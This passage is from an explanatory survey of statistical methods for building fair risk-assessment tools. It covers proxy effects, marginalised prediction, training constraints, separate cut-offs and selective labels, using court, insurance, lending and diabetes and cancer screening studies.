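Barnatchez and colleagues observe that the first of these was already implicit in the work of Coston and colleagues. It is plausible when an agency trains a tool on its own recent records and uses it on similar people, but less plausible when the tool is used in another place. In the invented court, 60% of defendants with a record belong to group 1. If a neighbouring county had the same risks within each group but only 30% of its defendants with a record belonged to group 1, the correct score there would be 36%, but the first court's tool would still give 42%. A developer who trains with the attribute therefore needs to check how the attribute is distributed wherever the tool will be used.

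The researchers tested 90% intervals on simulated data with 5, 10 or 15 confounders missing from the new population. Intervals that ignored the missing confounders contained the outcome too often or too rarely at every sample size, and the problem grew with the number of confounders. Whether they contained it too often or too rarely depended on how the researchers measured the model's mistakes, so a developer could not fix the problem just by widening the intervals. Both new methods produced intervals that contained the outcome close to 90% of the time, and the main proposal's intervals were no wider than the weighted method's.

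Another test used 1,000 partly artificial datasets created from a trial of an education programme. Ignoring the confounders again gave the least accurate coverage, and also the widest intervals. The weighted method did well at all sample sizes, while the main proposal was slightly inaccurate, possibly because its additional models were hard to estimate. The weighted method, which is simpler, may therefore be good enough in practice.

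A 90% interval is meant to contain the outcome for 90% of the new population as a whole. It could do so by containing the outcome for 95% of a group that makes up 60% of the population and for only 82.5% of everyone else. An agency that cares about equal accuracy would have to check the coverage for each group separately.

### Choosing a method in practice

Coston and colleagues recommend building all three kinds of model and comparing their estimated errors. Computing time is rarely an obstacle, because the doubly robust method takes at most about three times as long as the common practice. In the Allegheny test, each first-stage model took 15 seconds to train on a laptop, and each second-stage model took four and a half minutes.

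**Sample size.** Splitting the records into thirds leaves each model with less data, which matters most when few cases received the decision under study. A county with 3,000 past defendants, 20% of whom were released, would have about 200 released defendants in each third to fit the outcome model. The plug-in method with five-part cross-fitting would fit it on about 480. If even 480 is too few to estimate how risk depends on the attribute, treatment-conditional regression may be more accurate despite its bias, and the developers should disclose that bias.

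Dividing by a very small propensity can produce pseudo-outcomes so large that a few defendants dominate the final regression. For example, if a group's risk is 50% and judges released only 1% of its members, a released defendant who caused harm gets a pseudo-outcome of 50.5, and one who did not gets −49.5.

Vansteelandt and Morzywołek analysed data from 3,728 intensive care patients with kidney injury at Ghent University Hospital. They predicted each patient's risk of death within seven days if doctors started dialysis within 24 hours of diagnosis, which they did for only a minority of patients. The doubly robust method performed poorly because some patients had extreme probabilities of receiving early dialysis. The methods gave more similar predictions of the risk without early dialysis, since most patients had gone without it. *On Weighted Orthogonal Learners for Heterogeneous Treatment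 Effects* (2023), which examines the effect of the same treatment, reports that doubly robust results varied greatly between runs of the analysis.

A common precaution is to limit the estimated propensities. Barnatchez and colleagues kept theirs between 0.025 and 0.975, which would reduce the 50.5 in the example to 20.5. The limits make the results more stable but weaken the correction for people whose estimated propensities fall outside them, so the outcome model has to be right about those people. Developers can also use the plug-in method, which does not divide by the propensity. It still has to extrapolate from the few cases that received the decision, but this problem is easier to overlook because the results look stable.

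The doubly robust method can also give impossible scores. In the simulations by Vansteelandt and Morzywołek with a yes-or-no outcome, between 2% and 7% of its predictions were below zero or above one. They propose the i-learner, which first adjusts the outcome model so that the doubly robust correction is close to zero. The final regression can then use ordinary predictions, which stay within the possible range. The i-learner was more stable than the doubly robust method on the hospital data, but the simpler plug-in variant did better than the i-learner in the simulations with a yes-or-no outcome.

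**Missing inputs.** Both methods require developers to decide in advance which inputs the tool will have. According to *LLM-Driven Treatment Effect Estimation Under Inference Time Text Confounding* (2025), this is unrealistic in some medical settings, where the training data contain full clinical records but a new patient supplies only a written description of symptoms, which may be incomplete. Courts and welfare agencies with standard records are less likely to have this problem, but developers should allow a field that staff often leave blank only if they have a plan for handling the blanks.

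The finished tool can be a short table of points, like the PSA, even if the first-stage models are complex, because they aren't needed to score a new case. The final regression should still include everyone. A simple model cannot fit all cases equally well, and one fitted only to released defendants will fit best the kinds of people judges tended to release. If judges rarely released people with long records, the points for a long record could be badly wrong even where race was not a confounder. As Vansteelandt and Morzywołek explain, fitting the model to values for all cases gives the closest approximation for the whole population that a model of that form allows.

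Developers can check whether the final model is too simple by grouping past cases by each important input and comparing each group's average score with its average first-stage prediction. If people with five or more convictions get an average score of 35% from the tool but their first-stage predictions average 50%, the points table needs another category.

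## Removing the attribute's influence through the remaining inputs

In the invented court, the correct score for defendants with a record is 42%. It is that high partly because Group 1, the riskier group, makes up 60% of defendants with a record but only 20% of those without one. A record therefore raises a defendant's score, whichever group they belong to, partly because it makes membership in Group 1 more likely.

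The reason lies in the weights in the formula for the correct score:

ν(v) = Σ μ(v, z) p(z | v)

A record raises the risk within each group, and it also changes p(z | v), the share of people with inputs v who belong to group z. The proxy effect is the part of an allowed input's weight that comes from the input standing in for the excluded attribute.

### Calculating the proxy effect

*Equal Protection Under Algorithms* derives the proxy effect from the omitted-variable formula, which economists use to work out how a regression changes when it leaves out a relevant variable. Suppose that one allowed input and the attribute each add a fixed amount to the risk, and that the input also predicts the attribute:

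Y = β₀ + β₁V + β₂Z + error

Z = α₀ + α₁V + error

Substituting the second equation into the first gives

Y = (β₀ + β₂α₀) + (β₁ + β₂α₁)V + error.

A regression on V alone therefore gives the input a weight of β₁ + β₂α₁, where β₁ is the difference the input makes among people in the same group and β₂α₁ is the proxy effect.

In the court, a record raises the risk by 20 percentage points within each group, and belonging to group 1 raises it by another 20. Group 1's share is 40 points higher among people with a record than among people without one. The proxy effect is therefore 0.2 × 0.4, or 8 points. Adding the 20 points for the record itself gives the full 28-point difference between the correct scores of 42% and 14%.

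The proxy effect is zero if the attribute doesn't predict the outcome once the model includes the allowed inputs, or if the input doesn't predict the attribute. It can also be negative. If a charge is rare in the riskier group, a model without the attribute will treat that charge as safer than it is within either group.

The attribute's weight, β₂, may reflect something correlated with the attribute rather than the attribute itself. Virginia's sentencing commission, for example, thought race stood in for poverty. If so, a record might also predict missed hearings partly because poorer people are more likely to have a record. Removing the proxy effect of race would remove the part of this link that comes from differences between racial groups, but not the part that exists among people of the same race.

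### Marginalised prediction

Developers can remove the proxy effect by using the same group weights for everybody:

m(v) = Σ μ(v, z) p(z)

The result is a marginalised prediction, where p(z) is each group's share of the whole population. Group 1 makes up 800 of the court's 2,000 defendants, or 40%. A defendant with a record scores 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 30% = 38%, and a defendant without one scores 0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 10% = 18%.

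| Prior record | Attribute deleted before training | Correct average, ν(v) | Marginalised prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 36.7% | 42% | 38% |
| No | 12.4% | 14% | 18% |
| Difference | 24.2 points | 28 points | 20 points |

If the court released everyone, only the middle column would match what happened. The marginalised prediction would be four points too low for people with a record and four points too high for people without one. Its advantage is that a record raises the score by only the 20 points it adds within each group.

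The first step is the same as in the plug-in method. To score a new defendant, the tool calculates one prediction for each group and averages them with the fixed weights, so it doesn't need the defendant's own group. But if nearly everyone with a certain input belongs to group 1, the model has little data for predicting how members of group 0 with that input would behave. The plug-in method gives such predictions almost no weight.

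The fixed weights must come from all past cases. Only 250 of the 1,270 defendants whom judges released, or 19.7%, belong to group 1. Weights based only on released defendants would give scores of 33.9% and 13.9% instead of 38% and 18%, about four points too low. The judges' past treatment of group 1 would again affect the scores, through the weights.

Economists, lawyers and actuaries have all proposed versions of this method. In *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, Pope and Sydnor (2011) tested theirs on data from a US programme that selects unemployed people for help finding work. They aimed to eliminate proxy effects while losing less accuracy than a ban on contentious inputs such as zip codes would. Yang and Dobbie adapted the method for courts as the "colorblinding-inputs" algorithm, which fits a regression that includes race, then calculates scores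 using the average value of race for every defendant.

*A Multi-Task Network Approach for Calculating Discrimination-Free Insurance Prices* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2022) presents the actuarial version and distinguishes three prices. The best-estimate price uses all the information, including the protected attribute. The unawareness price is the average claim among customers with the same allowed inputs, and is the insurance counterpart of ν(v). The discrimination-free price averages the best-estimate prices over a fixed distribution of the attribute.

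In a linear regression, giving everyone the average value of the attribute produces the same score as averaging the groups' predictions, but this isn't true in a logistic regression, which is more common for yes-or-no outcomes. If the court used the average value in a logistic regression, it would get scores of 37.6% and 16.0% instead of 38% and 18%. Developers who use logistic regression should average the groups' predictions instead.

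### Evidence from New York City

Yang and Dobbie tested these ideas on arraignments in New York City between November 2008 and November 2013. They started with 379,048 cases of non-Hispanic Black and white men that did not end at arraignment, and kept the 264,379 in which the defendant was released before trial. (The paper reports this share as about 85%, but its counts work out to 70%.) About 76% of the released defendants were Black. 16% of the Black defendants and 10% of the white defendants missed a hearing.

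The researchers predicted missed hearings from 11 inputs similar to those of the PSA, with and without race. They also fitted a model only on white defendants. The table gives the change in predicted risk, in percentage points, for some of the inputs.

| Input | Race included | Race deleted | White defendants only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten more years of age | −2.6 | −2.8 | −1.2 |
| One more prior failure to appear | +2.4 | +2.4 | +2.8 |
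| One more prior felony conviction | −1.0 | −0.8 | −1.4 |
| Violent felony charge | −5.6 | −5.4 | −3.1 |
| Drug charge | −3.8 | −3.9 | −0.2 |
| Drink-driving charge | −6.4 | −7.2 | −4.2 |
| Property charge | −1.3 | −1.5 | +2.6 |
| Black | +3.5 | not used | not used |

Deleting race changed most of the weights by 0.2 points or less. The drink-driving weight changed the most, from −6.4 to −7.2, and the omitted-variable formula accounts for the difference. Among defendants with otherwise identical inputs, those facing a drink-driving charge were 22.3 percentage points less likely to be Black. Multiplying this by the 3.5-point weight on race gives the 0.8-point change. The other proxy effects were small because race added only 3.5 points to the predicted risk and the 11 inputs explained only 8.5% of the variation in race. A tool with hundreds of inputs could predict race much better.

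The researchers then ranked the defendants by predicted risk under each model and simulated releasing the safest 50%, 70% or 90%.

| Result | Share released | Race included | Race deleted | Marginalised | White defendants only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black share of those released | 50% | 63.6% | 69.5% | 70.4% | 70.3% |
| | 70% | 69.0% | 71.8% | 72.2% | 71.8% |
| | 90% | 73.8% | 74.3% | 74.3% | 74.5% |
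| Missed hearings among those released | 50% | 8.35% | 8.38% | 8.40% | 8.42% |
| | 70% | 10.13% | 10.20% | 10.23% | 10.29% |
| | 90% | 12.58% | 12.61% | 12.60% | 12.90% |

Deleting race had a much larger effect than removing the proxy effects that remained. With half of the defendants released, deletion raised the Black share by 5.9 points, and marginalised prediction raised it by another 0.9. Yang and Dobbie calculate that the second change would free 1,700 more Black defendants over the five years if the city applied the model to everyone. That is about 1% of the Black defendants whom the model without race would detain, though Yang and Dobbie call the reduction substantial. The loss of accuracy was also tiny, at roughly one extra missed hearing per 5,000 people released.

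Results were similar when the outcome was a new arrest. If half of the defendants were released, marginalised prediction would free 1,600 more Black defendants than deleting race would, and the white-only model would free 3,800 more.

### Proxy effects mixed with selection

All of these figures come from defendants who were released before trial. When race is deleted, the change in an input's weight depends on how well that input predicts race in these data, and past release decisions can strengthen or weaken that relationship.

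In the court, group 1 makes up 33% of released defendants with a record and 12% of those without one. The difference is 21 points, compared with 40 among all defendants, because judges detained so many members of group 1 with records that a record became a weaker sign of group membership among those released. An analyst using only released defendants would find that a record has a weight of 20 points when the regression includes the group and 24.2 when it doesn't. The proxy effect would appear to be 4.2 points, but among all defendants it is 8.

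The New York comparison therefore describes a common type of tool, one trained on released defendants without using race. It does not show how large the proxy effects would be in a tool that correctly estimated the average risk of all defendants. Measuring those effects would require data on the race, age, charges and record of the defendants in the other 114,669 cases.

The weights estimated with race included are less vulnerable to this problem. If the 11 inputs and race captured everything that influenced both release and missed hearings, these weights would be the same for detained defendants, provided that the regression had the right form. But the model left out factors that New York law required judges to consider, such as employment, family ties and the weight of the evidence. The simulation can't be used to measure how much these omissions matter, because it selected only from defendants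 who had been released.

### What fixed weights cost

A marginalised prediction is not calibrated. In the court, 42% of the defendants with a score of 38% would cause harm if released. A judge who released everyone with a score below 40% would release all of them, just as with the tool trained without the group column. Overall accuracy falls only slightly, with the mean squared error among all defendants rising from 0.182 to 0.184. The miscalibration matters more for decisions that depend on a threshold near the affected scores.

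For insurers, poor calibration also affects who buys the product. In *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing*, Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022) observe that discrimination-free prices typically fail auto-calibration, the requirement that customers who pay the same price have average claims equal to that price. If an insurer charges some customers more than their claims cost, a competitor can offer them a lower price and leave the insurer with those it undercharges. This risk arises only in markets, not in courts, and the paper lists it as a subject for further study.

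Removing the proxy effect also leaves groups with different average scores. In the court, the average marginalised prediction is 33% for group 1 and 24.7% for group 0, compared with 35% and 23.3% under the correct averages. Most of the gap remains because members of group 1 are more likely to have a record. Lindholm and colleagues construct an example in which the protected attribute adds nothing to the allowed inputs, so there is no proxy effect. The price still violates three popular definitions of fairness between groups, including the requirement that prices have the same distribution in every group.

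Switching to fixed weights lowers group 1's average score by two points. A lower score helps its members in court but would hurt them in a programme like the hospital's.

**Choice of weights.** Like the correct average, a marginalised prediction depends on the local mix of groups. If group 1 made up 60% of defendants instead of 40%, the scores would be 42% and 22% instead of 38% and 18%. Two insurers could likewise charge identical customers different prices because each insurer has a different mix of customers. They could avoid this by agreeing to use the same mix, such as the national population's, but an insurer's average price might then no longer match its average claim.

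The choice of weights doesn't affect a ranking if group membership adds the same amount to everyone's risk, because changing the weights then shifts every score equally. Yang and Dobbie's main model has this form, so their release simulation would have produced the same results with any fixed distribution of race.

**Interactions.** The weights matter more if an input affects risk differently in different groups. Suppose a record adds 30 points in group 1 and 10 in group 0. The marginalised prediction would add 18 points for a record if group 1 made up 40% of the population and 22 if it made up 60%. The average prediction may also be wrong. If the risk for members of group 1 with a record were 60% instead of 50%, the court's true average would be 31%, but the marginalised predictions would average 30%. An insurer in this position would collect less than it paid out. Lindholm and colleagues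 note that the insurer could make the totals match by choosing a different fixed distribution.

Yang and Dobbie are wary of a model that lets every input interact with race. They accept that it would be more accurate, but it could widen or narrow racial gaps, and they expect that an agency would often have to adjust the results by race afterwards. Averaging the model's predictions over a fixed distribution of race gives people with the same inputs the same score, whatever their race, but leaves open how much each group's pattern should influence that score.

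### Training only on white defendants

Another way to remove proxy effects is to fit the model on white defendants alone and use it for everyone. Because the training data covers only one race, no input can stand in for race. Yang and Dobbie call this the "minorities-as-whites" algorithm. It is equivalent to a marginalised prediction that gives all the weight to one group. Training on group 0 in the court would produce scores of 30% and 10%. The 20-point difference between them is right, but they average 20%, when the true average risk is 28%.

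This method assumes that the relationship between inputs and risk among white defendants is the right standard for everyone. The relationships differed between groups in New York, where a property charge was associated with a higher risk of missing a hearing among white defendants, but with a lower risk in the model fitted to both groups. Fitting the model only to white defendants also discarded three-quarters of the data, and when 90% of defendants were released, the resulting model led to more missed hearings than any other.

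Yang and Dobbie defend the method partly because white defendants' criminal records may be more accurate. If police arrest Black people more readily, a model trained on white defendants at least learns its weights from records that this practice has not distorted. But a Black defendant's arrests may then indicate less about his risk than the same number would about a white man's, as in Mayson's New Orleans example. The white-only model would treat the two records alike, and so overstate the Black man's risk even if its weights were accurate.

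Training a risk tool only on white offenders can widen the racial gap in its predictions. Berk and Elzarka (2019), in *Almost Politically Acceptable Criminal Justice Risk Assessment*, analysed data on 300,000 people arraigned in a large US metropolitan area, with a model that combines many small decision trees. They left juvenile arrests and prior arrests for minor offences, over which police have more discretion, out of the inputs. When trained on everybody, the model predicted a violent rearrest for 12% of both white and Black offenders. When trained only on white offenders, it predicted one for 9% of white offenders and 16% of Black offenders. The actual rates were 7% for white offenders and 11% for Black offenders.

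Berk and Elzarka then tried to compensate for possible over-policing by replacing each Black offender's counts of prior arrests with their square roots. This raised the share predicted to commit a violent offence to 21%, probably because the model had been trained on ordinary counts and did not work properly with square roots. Halving the counts changed almost nothing. Retraining the white-only model to give violent rearrests less weight reduced the predicted shares to 3% and 5%, but the model then predicted far fewer violent rearrests than occurred in either group. The researchers warn that discounting violence also discounts the harm to its victims, many of whom are Black.

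### Making the inputs independent of race

Yang and Dobbie say they know of no systematic way to correct inputs that discrimination has distorted, and recommend looking for better-measured ones. Johndrow and Lum (2017), in *An algorithm for removing sensitive information*, change the inputs so that they contain no information about race. Their method finds a person's percentile within their racial group, then replaces the person's value with the one at the same percentile of the whole population. For example, if six prior arrests put someone at the 70th percentile of their group, and the 70th percentile of the whole population is four arrests, the model treats that person as having four.

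Adjusting each input separately isn't enough, because a combination of inputs could still reveal race. The researchers adjust the inputs in sequence, ranking each person among people of the same race who have similar values on the inputs already adjusted. Many people share the same number of arrests, so the method breaks ties at random. The researchers repeat the process 50 times and average the predictions to limit the effect of this randomness on any individual.

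They applied the method to ProPublica's data from Broward County, Florida, to predict rearrest within two years from age, sex, prior offences and three counts of juvenile charges. The distributions of predicted risk became nearly identical across racial groups. Accuracy fell only from 0.72 to 0.71 on a common measure, the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen person who was rearrested higher than a randomly chosen person who was not.

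The adjustment narrowed the gap between Black and white defendants in false positive rates but widened the gap in how often high-risk predictions were right. The false positive rate fell from 24% to 18% for Black defendants and rose from 13% to 22% for white defendants. The share of high-risk predictions that were right rose from 71% to 75% for Black defendants and fell from 67% to 63% for white defendants. Johndrow and Lum give these comparisons limited weight because they consider rearrest a biased measure of reoffending. They argue that without reliable evidence of a difference in offending, a model should assume that the groups are equally risky.

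This assumption goes well beyond removing proxy effects. Marginalised prediction allows a group with more prior convictions to have a higher average score. The transformation removes that difference, whether it comes from policing or from behaviour. If the groups actually differ in how often they offend, the adjusted scores will understate the risk in one and overstate it in the other.

The method also requires each new defendant's race to rank the person within the right group. Two people with the same criminal record but different races can therefore get different scores. In the court, the method would have to treat a third of the people in group 1 who have a record as if they had none, and a quarter of the people in group 0 who have no record as if they had one. An agency that may use race only in training cannot adopt the method, even though the final model has no race column.

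### Working with incomplete or scrambled data on the attribute

Marginalised prediction needs the attribute only in training, but many insurers lack it even then. Lindholm and colleagues designed a neural network for an insurer that knows the attribute of only some of its customers. The network uses only the allowed inputs, produces a separate price for each group, and predicts any missing attribute. On artificial data, it was about as accurate as an ordinary network when the attribute was known for everyone. It did much better when the attribute was often missing and the ordinary network had to discard those customers' records.

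In *Discrimination-Free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes*, Zhang, Liu and Shi (2026) consider an insurer that never sees the attribute. A trusted outside organisation holds a randomly scrambled version of it and fits the model for the insurer. Each customer's recorded group is the true one with a known probability, such as 90%, so nobody can be sure of any individual's group.

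Their simulation of 5,000 customers illustrates the problem. Women make up 45% of all customers but 80% of smokers. At age 50, smoking adds 100 to a customer's expected claims and being a woman adds 120. A price that ignores sex would be 496 for smokers and 336 for non-smokers, a difference of 160. Averaging the prices for men and women, weighted by their shares of all customers, gives 454 for smokers and 354 for non-smokers, a difference of exactly the 100 that smoking adds.

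The organisation can estimate such prices from scrambled data because it knows how the scrambling mixes the groups. If two groups of equal size have average claims of 500 and 400, and 90% of the recorded labels are true, the recorded groups will average 490 and 410. The mixing has reduced the difference from 100 to 80, and the organisation can reverse the calculation. If only 70% of the labels are true, the difference shrinks to 40, so reversing the calculation magnifies any random error in the data two and a half times. In the simulation, accuracy declined slightly when the share of true labels fell from 90% to 80%, and much more when it fell to 70%.

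If the organisation does not know how often the labels are true, it can estimate this from customers whose other information makes their group certain. Zhang and colleagues found that guessing too low causes larger errors than guessing too high. In the example with 70% true labels, where the actual difference is 100, assuming 65% would give an estimate of 133, while assuming 75% would give 80. Tests on health insurance data from 1,338 people, with sex as the protected attribute, showed the same pattern.

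## Two other designs: group constraints in training and open use of the attribute

Marginalised prediction stops the allowed inputs from standing in for the attribute, but groups can still have different average scores. Some developers want to equalise results, such as the share of each group that gets a loan. They can use the attribute in training to push the model towards equal results, then score new people without it. Where the law permits, they can also use the attribute openly, as an input or to set a different cut-off for each group.

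### How training constraints work

Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, call methods that apply group constraints in training disparate learning processes. Ordinary training finds the weights that best fit the recorded outcomes. A disparate learning process adds a limit on the gap between groups, or a penalty that grows with the gap. Developers need to know the group of each person in the training data to calculate the gap, but the finished formula does not use group membership.

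In the invented court, three-quarters of group 1 have a prior record, compared with a third of group 0. A tool whose only input is whether a defendant has a record, and which recommends detention more often for those who do, will recommend it for a larger share of group 1. A group constraint could equalize the groups' recommendation rates only by making the tool ignore the record, even though a record adds 20 percentage points to the risk within each group.

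A tool with more inputs can keep using the record and offset its effect with another input that differs between the groups, even one unrelated to risk. Lipton and colleagues demonstrated this with 2,000 simulated job applicants. Past employers had hired on work experience alone. Men averaged about 11 years of experience and women about 5, and women had longer hair. A model trained to equalise hiring rates nearly did so by favouring long hair. It rejected several short-haired women with at least 12 years of experience, whom the employers would have hired, and accepted several long-haired men with too little experience.

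The researchers then used real data on about 9,000 applicants to a master's programme in computer science. Men and women had almost equal admission rates, so the researchers created discrimination by relabelling a quarter of the admitted women as rejected. The other inputs predicted sex only slightly better than chance. Even so, the constraint mostly helped applicants whose interests and countries of origin were more typical of women, and hurt those with more typically male profiles. Five of the 43 applicants it changed from admission to rejection were women.

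*Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) points out that the constraint favours applicants in fields that more women have chosen, such as human-computer interaction, over applicants in male-dominated fields, such as machine learning. A woman who wanted to study machine learning would have a worse chance of admission because few women had done so before her.

### Why separate cut-offs do better

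Suppose a university wants to admit 30% of women and 30% of men. It could estimate each applicant's chance of success using all the information, including sex, and admit the top 30% of each group. Any other rule that admitted the same shares would have to pass over someone with a higher estimate for someone of the same sex with a lower one. Lipton and colleagues use this argument to prove that separate cut-offs are at least as accurate as any disparate learning process with the same admission rates. Separate cut-offs also preserve the ranking within each group, and the university can set them so that no woman loses a place.

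The researchers compared the two approaches on five public datasets. They measured the selection rate of the disadvantaged group as a percentage of the other group's rate, so 100% means equal rates. The last column shows the percentage separate cut-offs achieved at the same accuracy as the constrained model.

| Dataset | Attribute | No constraint | Training constraint | Separate cut-offs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
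| Income | Sex | 31% | 29% | 53% |
| Bank marketing | Marital status | 82% | 102% | 100% |
| Credit card default | Sex | 88% | 85% | 100% |
| Staff leaving | Marital status | 65% | 69% | 100% |
| Customers leaving | Marital status | 49% | 84% | 100% |

In the income and credit data, the constraint slightly widened the gap, because the method only approximates its target. The proof that separate cut-offs are better assumes that the estimated probabilities are correct, which they may not be if the dataset is small or unrepresentative.

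Another reason to avoid training constraints in risk tools is that a judge needs to know what a score of 30% means, and Lipton and colleagues observe that it is unclear what a constrained model's output estimates. They prefer to estimate the probability first and let policymakers decide how to act on it.

### Equal results do not correct for past decisions

A disparate learning process uses the attribute in training, as the plug-in and doubly robust methods do, but it does so to compare the groups' results. It does not estimate how the attribute affected past decisions or what would have happened to the people whom judges detained, so it does not correct for runtime confounding.

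Suppose the court tool's developers train it on released defendants and require equal average scores for the two groups. With only the record as an input, the tool must give everyone the same score, and the best fit is the rate of harm among released defendants, 21%. If judges had released everyone, 28% would have caused harm. If judges had favoured group 1 instead, the same procedure would give everyone 31%. The scores are wrong in both cases, even though the groups have equal averages.

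### Equalising errors on a selected sample

Developers often try to equalise error rates instead, so that the tool makes the same share of mistakes in each group. They can usually measure those errors only in cases with recorded outcomes. Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, studied what happens when the tool then scores everyone.

Suppose a lender has approved nearly all past applicants from group A, but only those with strong credit files from group B. It now uses a tool that approves 80% of the past borrowers in each group who repaid. Group B's past borrowers have better scores than its other creditworthy applicants, so among all applicants who would repay, the tool might approve 80% in group A but only 60% in group B. Kallus and Zhou show that the remaining gap equals the difference between the two groups' changes in approval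 rate, which here are zero for group A and a 20-point drop for group B.

Under certain conditions, the remaining gap provably harms the same group that past decision-makers treated more harshly. Many of the group B members in the records were good enough to pass a harsh test, so a high cut-off looks harmless. In a simulation with 100,000 loan applicants, the cut-off for the disadvantaged group was always higher than it would have been with data on everyone.

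Kallus and Zhou also trained a model on New York City's records of police stops to predict who was illegally carrying a weapon. They set a cut-off for each racial group so that the model would target 11% of the innocent people in each group in those records. They then reweighted the records to match each precinct's population by race, and estimated that among the city's residents the model would still target 11% of innocent white people, but 14% of innocent Black people, 15% of innocent Black Hispanic people and 20% of innocent white Hispanic people.

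These estimates assume that, within each precinct and racial group, the other recorded facts would look similar for people police stopped and people they did not. This assumption is doubtful because those facts include the officers' reasons for suspicion. The exact size of the gaps is therefore uncertain, but equal rates in the stop records do not guarantee equal rates in the city.

*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) extends the point to repeated lending decisions. If a lender compares approval rates only among people it approved, the rate is 100% in every group and the gap is always zero. Predicting whether rejected applicants would have repaid helps only if the predictions are good. Suppose the lender rejects half of one group and a fifth of the other, and overestimates the repayment rate of rejected applicants by 10 percentage points in both.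 It will overestimate overall repayment by 5 points in the first group and 2 in the second, and so misjudge the gap in repayment by 3 points.

A lender that kept all its applications can do better by weighting each approved applicant by one over their chance of approval. This relies on training ignorability.

### Equalising errors that past help has distorted

The problem also arises when every case has a recorded outcome but past interventions changed some of those outcomes. *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* gives the example of a school that wants to predict who will fail an exam without tutoring. Only boys were free to attend past tutoring sessions, and everyone tutored passed, including some boys who would otherwise have failed. A model that perfectly predicts who would fail without tutoring will therefore appear to make more false predictions about boys, and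 adjusting it to remove this gap would make a fair model unfair.

The paper tests such a correction on the simulated population described earlier, in which two equally risky groups received different amounts of help. It measures how far scores fall below 100%, on average, among people who have the bad outcome. A higher number means the model understates their risk more.

| Share of group that received help | Recorded outcomes, before correction | Recorded outcomes, after correction | Outcomes without help, before correction | Outcomes without help, after correction |
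|---|---|---|---|---|
| 71% | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| 40% | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.64 |

The correction removed a small gap in the recorded outcomes but created a larger one in the outcomes that matter for deciding whom to help. It made the model further understate the risk of the group that had received less help, so an agency that used the corrected scores to allocate help would add to the earlier inequality.

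The paper proves that equal error rates on recorded outcomes imply equal error rates without intervention only if differences in who received help and how well it worked happen to cancel out. The researchers did not test the correction on Allegheny County's data, where these error rates were already balanced by race. The simulation therefore shows that the harm is possible, but not how common it is.

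### Using the attribute openly

The most direct alternative is to score each person with μ(v, z), the risk for people with the same allowed inputs and the same attribute. In the court, defendants with a record would get 50% or 30%, depending on their group, instead of 42%. This also removes the runtime confounding, because the tool no longer lacks a variable that influenced past decisions. If the three assumptions hold, developers can fit the model to released defendants and use it without a second stage.

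US law makes this design very difficult for courts and lenders to adopt. Most of the evidence about it comes from medicine, where many risk calculators still include race.

*Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment* (2021) argues for including race. Doctors want the most accurate prediction they can get from readily observed facts, and a fact can improve a prediction without causing the illness. Prediction therefore does not need the causal explanation for racial differences that some critics demand. The paper accepts that patients may prefer their doctors not to use race, but suggests they might agree to it if the health benefits were large enough.

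An agency that uses race openly can include it in the estimate and apply one cut-off to everybody, or it can choose different cut-offs to equalise results. The two choices can have opposite effects, as research on diabetes screening illustrates.

### Diabetes screening

*Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening* (Coots, Saghafian and colleagues, 2023) used a national health survey of about 18,000 adults to predict diabetes from age and body mass index, with and without race and ethnicity. Research suggests screening is worthwhile above a risk of about 1.5%. The race-blind model gave a 1% risk to Asian patients who had diabetes at a rate of about 2%, and a 2% risk to white patients whose rate was just under 1.5%. Including race largely removed these errors.

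In *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023), Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues calculate that the race-blind model would fail to recommend screening for nearly 14% of Asian patients who would benefit from it. It would also recommend screening for about 9% of White patients for whom the costs outweigh the benefits.

The health gains from fixing these mistakes were still small. Coots and colleagues assumed that screening costs $100, including the patient's time, and that detecting a case is worth $7,000. Under these assumptions, including race was worth about $1.50 per person on average. The gain was nearly $8 for Asian patients, $1.60 for White patients, and almost nothing for Black and Hispanic patients. Most people got the same recommendation from both models, and the rest had a risk close to the cut-off. For someone with a 2% risk, screening is worth $140 and costs $100, so skipping screening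 loses only $40.

This reasoning holds only if the agency can help everyone who would benefit. If the budget covered only the riskiest half of Americans, the cut-off would be about 6%, and people just below it would lose much more by missing out. Coots and colleagues estimate that including race would then benefit racial minorities about ten times as much. A hospital programme with few places resembles this situation.

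Separate cut-offs would harm patients in both groups here. With a single cut-off of 1.5% and a model that includes race, doctors would screen 93% of Asian patients and 76% of White patients. To screen 85% of each group, they would need cut-offs of about 2.5% for Asian patients and 1% for White patients. Doctors would then turn away Asian patients who would benefit from screening and screen White patients who would not. Equalising the share of diabetes cases that screening misses would require similar separate cut-offs.

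### Colorectal cancer

The benefits of including race were more mixed in a study of cancer recurrence. In *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence*, Khor, Haupt and colleagues (2023) analysed 4,230 patients who had surgery in a large Southern California health system. They compared a model without race to one that included race and let its effect vary with cancer stage. They then counted the errors that would result if doctors closely monitored everyone with a predicted risk above 5%.

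| Group | Recurrence within three years | Recurrences missed, without race | Recurrences missed, with race | False alarms, without race | False alarms, with race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 9.5% | 3.1% | 7.9% | 69.1% | 64.1% |
| Black | 13.8% | 8.3% | 7.0% | 65.0% | 74.9% |
| Hispanic | 13.0% | 12.0% | 9.2% | 70.0% | 75.7% |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 12.5% | 10.0% | 1.6% | 64.4% | 81.9% |

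Including race reduced missed recurrences in every minority group but raised the false alarm rate, the share of patients without a recurrence whom the model marks for monitoring. It also more than doubled missed recurrences among White patients and widened the largest gap in false alarm rates from 5.6 to 17.8 percentage points.

Khor and colleagues conclude that including race made the model fairer on several measures, including calibration. But the evidence that this would improve care is weak. The study had 554 Black patients, of whom roughly 76 had a recurrence, so the improvement from 8.3% to 7.0% represents about one patient. When the researchers weighed detected recurrences against unnecessary monitoring, the model with race did slightly worse overall, and worse for both White and Black patients. Two other, more complex models, one of which fitted each group separately, missed recurrences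 at more equal rates across groups but were less accurate overall.

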